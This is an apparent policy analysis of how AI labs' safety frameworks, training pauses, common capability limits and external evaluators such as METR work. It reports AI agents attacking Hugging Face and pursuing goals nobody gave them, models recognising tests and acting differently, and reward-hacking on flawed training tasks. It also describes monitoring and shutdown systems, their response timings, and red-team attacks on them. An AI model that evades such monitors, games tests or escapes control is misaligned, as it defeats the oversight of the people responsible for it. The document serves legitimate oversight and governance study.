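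OpenAI has described the decision to pause training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), by the news aggregator ai-today.org. OpenAI doesn't appear to have quantified that disadvantage.

### Who decided, and whether they had to

OpenAI's safety framework didn't require the two-week pause. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework commits it to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, which it could have done while training continued. OpenAI described the pause as a choice, writing that it "wanted to take the time" to meet its standards. Altman wrote that the company would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards.

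The restrictions on Astra come closest to being required by the framework. Once OpenAI forecast that the model might be Critical, it had to add safeguards during development and stop any work that lacked them. Management still had wide discretion over which safeguards were adequate, and therefore over how much work stopped.

Whether the framework required the September halt depends on which model reached the internet. If that model was at the Critical level, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards around its development, and the unplanned internet connection was strong evidence that OpenAI lacked them. If the model was less capable, management could probably choose whether to halt.

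The framework may have influenced decisions that it didn't dictate. OpenAI was testing Astra against a threshold it had written down more than a year earlier, so when the results came in, staff who wanted to slow down could point to an agreed danger level instead of arguing from scratch that the model was worrying.

It is much harder to establish who made the decisions, because OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September and mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an internal record should exist.

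There is apparently no public record of the board or its Safety and Security Committee requesting, ordering or approving either pause. The committee may well have been involved, since OpenAI had assigned it to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and it has the power to halt a release. Its chair testified about two formal requests for delay, but outsiders don't know which models he meant.

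This gap limits what outsiders can learn about enforcement from the pauses. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes accept a costly delay. But if the executives made both decisions themselves, the pauses provide no evidence that anyone else could have forced them to delay.

### What OpenAI kept after the pauses

OpenAI made several changes that outlasted the pauses. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which removes the most direct way for a model in training to attack an outside company. It also began requiring written safety arguments for training runs and built a central system for stopping runs.

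The September guidelines divide the safety documentation for a training run into three parts, according to 卜. In one part, the training team must explain how it reduces the chance that the model learns bad behaviour, for example by finding and repairing flawed tasks that reward cheating. It must also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other two parts cover how the model is isolated and the monitoring that would detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its models do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

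The guidelines give the Safety and Security Committee access to this documentation, and give auditors enough access to check its claims. This would make the committee less dependent on executives to tell it what is happening. It could read the argument for a run, including any weaknesses the team admits, without waiting for something to go wrong.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the company's system of the same name for stopping models. The system connects every job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research infrastructure. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so cutting off its output stops both its actions and the supply of new attempts. Control Room cuts off output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room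 itself goes down.

Being able to stop a model quickly doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Suppose the monitoring system flags a model in training for probing a system it shouldn't touch. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Control Room could then cut off the model in 35 seconds, but the model might already have been running for an hour.

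This is a real and fairly demanding duty to stop, because staff have to pause if they are still unsure. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That protects against an alert that everyone misses, but less well against a person who acknowledges it and lets the run continue. The guidelines also require staff to start pausing all affected runs if they discover a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety documentation.

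These duties fall mainly on the people who operate training runs. The duties don't specify when, or for how long, executives must halt all frontier training after an incident, as OpenAI did in September. They would constrain executives more during a restart, because any of the senior reviewers could veto the run. But in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

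## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time for two weeks or less, which was short enough for the company to stay near the front. A year-long pause would be much harder to accept, because rivals could overtake it in that time. Some developers have therefore made competitor-dependent commitments, promises that apply or lapse depending on what rivals do.

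### The argument against pausing alone

When Anthropic removed its earlier pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the least careful one in the lead. Every developer can use this argument to excuse continuing. If five companies are close together, each can point to the other four, and none stops. The argument also applies however dangerous the model is, provided a rival has something similar or soon will. It appeals most to people who think their own company is more careful than the rest, which is easy for people inside a company to believe.

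It also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing gives other companies a reason to race. Amodei answers that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This probably does work for practices that rivals can copy without losing much, which isn't true of a long pause.

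Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Readers would then at least know that the company was using its rivals' behavior as an excuse.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes what the company will do in three situations. Only two can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research.

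In one scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it does. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a six-month lead, for example, it might spend four months improving safeguards, see a rival catching up, and resume development before the safeguards are finished.

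Appendix A can also require a delay when all the relevant rivals have strong safeguards. This requirement applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its overall level of protection, as far as it can tell, matches or exceeds theirs. If even one of these competitors can't make that argument, the requirement doesn't apply.

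In the remaining scenario, one rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. An example would be a filter that blocks many more dangerous biology questions using the same computing power. Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match the safeguard but doesn't necessarily have to delay anything. This duty applies to models of any ability, so it could matter sooner than those in the other two scenarios.

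These scenarios don't cover the situation people worry about most, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic has promised only to consider a pause.

Anthropic also judges all the evidence itself, and Appendix A doesn't require any outside body to confirm its conclusions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Both duties to delay depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals, who keep much of that evidence secret. Anthropic is therefore free to continue when it is unsure.

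When Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, it relied on its overall progress and its expectations for future models, not on a finding that any existing model had crossed the threshold. It might therefore have been about to develop a highly capable model, but probably neither duty to delay applied. Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no rival was close, because Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was starting to build its own successors across the industry. It also could not easily claim strong evidence that every close rival had contained the risk, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face a few months earlier.

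### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses differ

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets requirements for safeguards but lets OpenAI relax them if a rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and publicly acknowledge the change to its own requirements. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

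The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI must then keep its stricter standard, because it needs evidence about rivals before relaxing it, while Anthropic does not have to delay without such evidence.

If two companies both followed OpenAI's clause, they couldn't drive each other's safeguards down, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards part of the way towards its own level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the clause may change as OpenAI rewrites the framework.

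Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest of the three. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not attach conditions like OpenAI's, so it is unclear how many rivals would have to fall short, or by how much, before Google DeepMind did less.

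### An illustrative example with two companies

A simple game shows why two companies that would both prefer to pause might both continue. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

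A promise to pause together doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each company would still gain by secretly breaking it. Now let the other company detect cheating with probability *q*, after which both continue and get 1 each. A cheat gets 1 with probability *q* and 4 with probability 1 − *q*, so cheating is worth on average:

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*

Keeping the promise is worth 3, and cheating is worth 4 − 3*q*, where *q* is the chance of detection. Cheating is therefore worth less than keeping the promise once *q* exceeds one third. If the chance of detection is 10%, cheating is worth 3.7 and both companies have a reason to cheat. If it is 50%, cheating is worth 2.5.

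The one-third figure depends on the invented payoffs. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a large one, *q* would have to exceed about 78%. Slow detection also raises the threshold, because a cheat who is caught may keep part of the head start. If that cheat gets 2 instead of 1, and undetected cheating is still worth 4, *q* has to exceed one half.

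The model leaves out many other factors. In reality, there are more than two developers, and a pause is less valuable to those who join if one developer never does. A company could also mistakenly accuse another of cheating and end a pause that everyone was keeping. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, which helps cooperation because others may not trust a company that has cheated before. The payoffs also cover only the two companies, not the other people a dangerous AI model could harm. A company that gave enough weight to that harm might pause even if its rival continued.

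The model helps explain a weakness in Appendix A. If two developers promised to match their rivals' safeguards, but neither could get strong evidence about the other, both could continue development without breaking their promises. Promises to delay that depend on what competitors do need a way for rivals to check on each other.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

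He considers earlier calls for a pause premature because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying. Current models can do both, so researchers could learn a lot from them with more time. He thinks even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, access similar to an employee's.
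2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order makes sense in the two-company example, because embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise. The evaluators are the only measure that one company can adopt by itself.

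Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The most obvious obstacle is competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Two companies that privately agreed to delay their best models could look much like two manufacturers agreeing to hold back supply, whatever their motives. A government could reduce this problem by authorising the agreement or requiring the delay.

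OpenAI was discussing something similar that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other developers. He acknowledged that they might refuse.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and general pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait a set time before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A law could impose the same wait on every developer it covers, which would remove the main objection to pausing alone, at least within the country that passes it.

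### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Developers need something to measure if they are to slow down jointly. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

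Pachocki reasons that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so the loss gives a rough warning of them even when nobody knows which ones to test for. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

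He therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set another limit.

One difficulty is that developers' figures aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. Their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second would reach a fixed limit sooner even though it is no better at prediction. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for. Larsen,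 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

They are more worried about developers gaming the measure. A very capable model could learn never to use the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any text containing one, making its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell it from a legitimate change in training.

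A limit could also let unused progress build up, because developers would still have good reason to look for better training methods even if they couldn't yet use them in a large run. Once the limit was lifted, or someone broke it, a company could quickly catch up on much of the delayed progress. Someone could also steal the methods and use them without any limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help, since the delay gives more time for safety work, but they would prefer to restrict progress on training methods too. They also note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a developer has complied.

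### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation is that it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability.

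| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These results are strong evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements and acknowledged that it misses progress outside pretraining.

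Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

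Kaplan would also track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. Anthropic rewrote its definition of accelerated research twice between February and July 2026, and several competitors would find it even harder to agree on one. Pretraining loss, by contrast, is a single number that developers have before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to verify the measurements, which would help with models that outsiders can't otherwise see.

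A limit on computing power, which some critics would prefer, would also need inspectors with access to companies' records, because outside estimates can be far off. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

### What each company has promised to do alone

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to a common limit. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities may appear, and OpenAI has not promised to stop there. OpenAI staff told critics that the company wasn't yet making a specific proposal. OpenAI has published its loss data, which Pachocki admits gives competitors a clearer view of its position. Kaplan has also published data and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but Anthropic hasn't agreed to be bound by those measures.

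Anthropic has gone further on other points without waiting for its rivals. It committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with them. Its pretraining delay also doesn't depend on what any competitor does. The delay runs from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

A company may do much less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone, as the speed limit shows. Anthropic's own wait between training a model and using it for research is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If Anthropic adopted the longer wait now, rivals with no waiting period could use their newest models for research up to 90 days sooner after training than Anthropic could.

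Even so, a short pause may do a company less harm than the two-company example implies. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period and the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year. But they evidently didn't treat six weeks as a disaster, which gives other developers one less reason to refuse a similar pause.

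## How outsiders check whether a company keeps its framework

A developer that promises to match its rivals' safeguards needs a way to find out what those rivals are doing. The public has a similar problem with every promise in a safety framework, because the company's own account is usually the only evidence. Since 2025 a few outside organizations, most visibly METR, have gained enough access to check parts of that account.

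### Four things to check

Outsiders can check several different things, and each needs its own kind of access.

| What the outsider checks | What they need to see |
|---|---|
| Whether staff followed the framework's procedures | Dated records of tests, approvals and notices to the board |
| Whether the test results are right | The model itself, preferably without its safeguards, and the records of the company's own tests |
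| Whether the conclusion about risk is sound | The full risk assessment and the evidence behind it, including what the company withholds from the public |
| Whether a pause is really in force | Current records of what the company's computers are running, and staff who can explain them |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by holding every meeting on time but misjudging the risk.

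Outsiders who check a company's test results often have to trust much of what the company tells them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to try the model on a few tasks, with its reasoning visible. That is enough to notice if a model is far more capable than the company says, but METR could easily have missed a modest error in one of the 212 scores.

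A training pause is probably the hardest thing to check, because outsiders can see that a company hasn't released a model but can't see what its data centres are doing. A checker would have to look at all the company's computers, including rented ones, and judge whether a job that staff describe as a test or a small experiment is really training. They would also have to keep checking, since the company could resume the next day. No outside body appears to have published confirmation that OpenAI's runs stopped between 20 September and 1 October, or that Anthropic has kept to its current delay in pretraining.

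### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside checks on its conclusions about risk. It must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. In other cases, Anthropic says it will "work toward" external review and calls it an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

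Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead, for example because a model behaves well only when its situation looks like training. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

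Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it specifies that sensitivity or the risk of a leak is not sufficient reason. It can divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them.

Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports normally starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved them, so it can't influence that decision. If Anthropic sends a report to its board and the Trust on 1 March, the reviewers must have it by 8 March, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, by 7 April. The model may be in use throughout this period. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

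The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which claims they dispute and what would reduce the risk. They also judge Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted text, and must say whether any of their disagreements depend on it. This disclosure is useful because readers can tell when the public version doesn't contain the reasons for a reviewer's objection.

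Reviewers can't publish confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic promises not to restrict them otherwise, even if they criticise how it behaved during the review. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether something is confidential if the two sides disagree. It also gives reviewers no power to delay or stop a model.

Anthropic has separately promised to commission a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer would check, for instance, whether Risk Reports appeared on time and whether the board received its quarterly updates on suspected breaches, but not whether Anthropic judged the risk correctly.

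No such review appears to be public as of early December 2026, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to publish one. If Anthropic counts the year from February, when version 3.0 took effect, the first review of the new rules would be due around February 2027. For now, outsiders know about Anthropic's procedural lapses mainly from what the company has chosen to disclose.

### A right answer with poor evidence

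METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what checking a company's reasoning can add. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined a report on the danger that a model would deliberately undermine the people using it. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the full text.

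In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covered automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but thought Anthropic had not shown it to be true.

One important piece of evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research itself.

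METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. This is a concern for a safety framework, because Anthropic had made its decision in February, before that evidence existed.

METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report in response to the criticism, and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. It kept its first review online and recommended that people read that one. Otherwise, a company could correct its report after a bad review, and readers might not know what the reviewer had criticized.

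METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows a gap in the rules on redactions, which is that a company has less to redact if it leaves material out of its report in the first place. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it summarised but didn't publish. The company hadn't formally redacted any of this material and hadn't asked METR to comment on specific redactions, so METR didn't assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

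### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access later in the year. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on both questions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw measurements from several stages of training, results for unreleased models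 and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team had some internal disagreements.

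The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement and mean that part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

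The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. Research involves many vaguer tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and progress on those might be slower.

METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might, and METR found no shortage of data or computing power that seemed likely to hold progress back.

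These findings don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which is double the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. But if the new rate is 3, which METR considers possible, the same share gives a rate of 1.4 without AI, and 3 is slightly more than double that. METR did not publish this calculation, and there are other ways to estimate AI's contribution, but METR's range includes values above and below the threshold.

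People with similar information reached different conclusions. METR's official position was only that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy.

Access to unreleased models gave outsiders a more current view of Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old pace. The newer internal models make that hard to argue. An outsider relying only on released products would have been months behind.

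### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

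Readers therefore have METR's conclusion but only part of the case for it. METR could show the index scores, but the evidence that most influenced its staff is mostly missing. Mowshowitz says the analysis of what might slow progress is mostly missing too. The omissions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

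Even so, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that many people found alarming and say how much was missing. Readers who trust METR learned something important that they could not have learned from Anthropic's public documents.

### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

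METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But the company had built its threshold around a factor of 2, and a reader would naturally have taken the statement to mean that Anthropic was safely below it. The private report shows that Anthropic's staff weren't sure. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers the unredacted text.

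METR published both documents on 5 November, at least nine weeks after the August report came out. Anthropic's 30-day timetable applies to compulsory reviews and runs from the day the reviewer receives the report, so the delay was not necessarily a breach. But it is a long delay for a company whose models may be improving twice as fast as before.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. The dates don't prove that METR prompted this declaration. Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, but by then it had presumably seen METR's draft, since it had to decide what to redact. METR could therefore have influenced either statement. No model was stopped as a direct result of METR's findings, and METR had no authority to stop one.

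### Evaluators who work inside the company

The main difference between an embedded evaluator and an ordinary reviewer is that the evaluator stays at the company. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to employees. They could use this access to verify safety commitments, find blind spots and report incidents. An embedded evaluator could check whether a company has paused training, which a reviewer who receives a finished report can't.

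Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this kind of access to METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers and desks, and can use the company's tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR had been working on acceleration for two months by then, so its November findings came mostly from work done under an earlier, more limited arrangement.

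Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions METR publishes. However, the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In METR's November assessment, an early example of this arrangement, Anthropic couldn't suppress the conclusion but could remove most of the best evidence for it.

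These terms may have been hard to negotiate. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but much less authority. A bank supervisor works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank has no right to remove its supervisors. METR's staff can report what they see, subject to redactions, but Anthropic invited them and could presumably end the arrangement. None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or a release.

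OpenAI has opened up to outsiders more piecemeal. Altman said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes a check of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In October, METR added a three-week exercise to the list, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. METR also briefly investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack.

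These projects tested real safeguards, which is in some ways more informative than reviewing documents, because an attack on a monitoring system either succeeds or fails. But each was a separate project, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent team like METR's at Anthropic. In its training guidelines, however, OpenAI envisages auditors with enough access to check its safety documentation, and it has promised outside auditors under the White House accord.

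### Scoring companies from public evidence

Outsiders without special access can compare what companies promised with what they have disclosed. METR, for example, counted the signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published a framework, and anyone can repeat that count.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for each of the eight voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and protection against theft. They then scored sixteen companies on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

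A score of zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its models, and companies have some good reasons to say little about security. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. But if a company promises the public something and then discloses nothing about it, the public can't check whether the company kept its promise.

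The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies more on expert judgement in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and an outside panel grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

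Scorecard grades are easy to understand and may put pressure on companies that care about their ranking. They also partly reflect opinions about what makes a good safety plan, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still get a D. A scorecard can reveal that a company has weakened its framework or failed to publish a report it promised, but it can't detect a training run that should have stopped.

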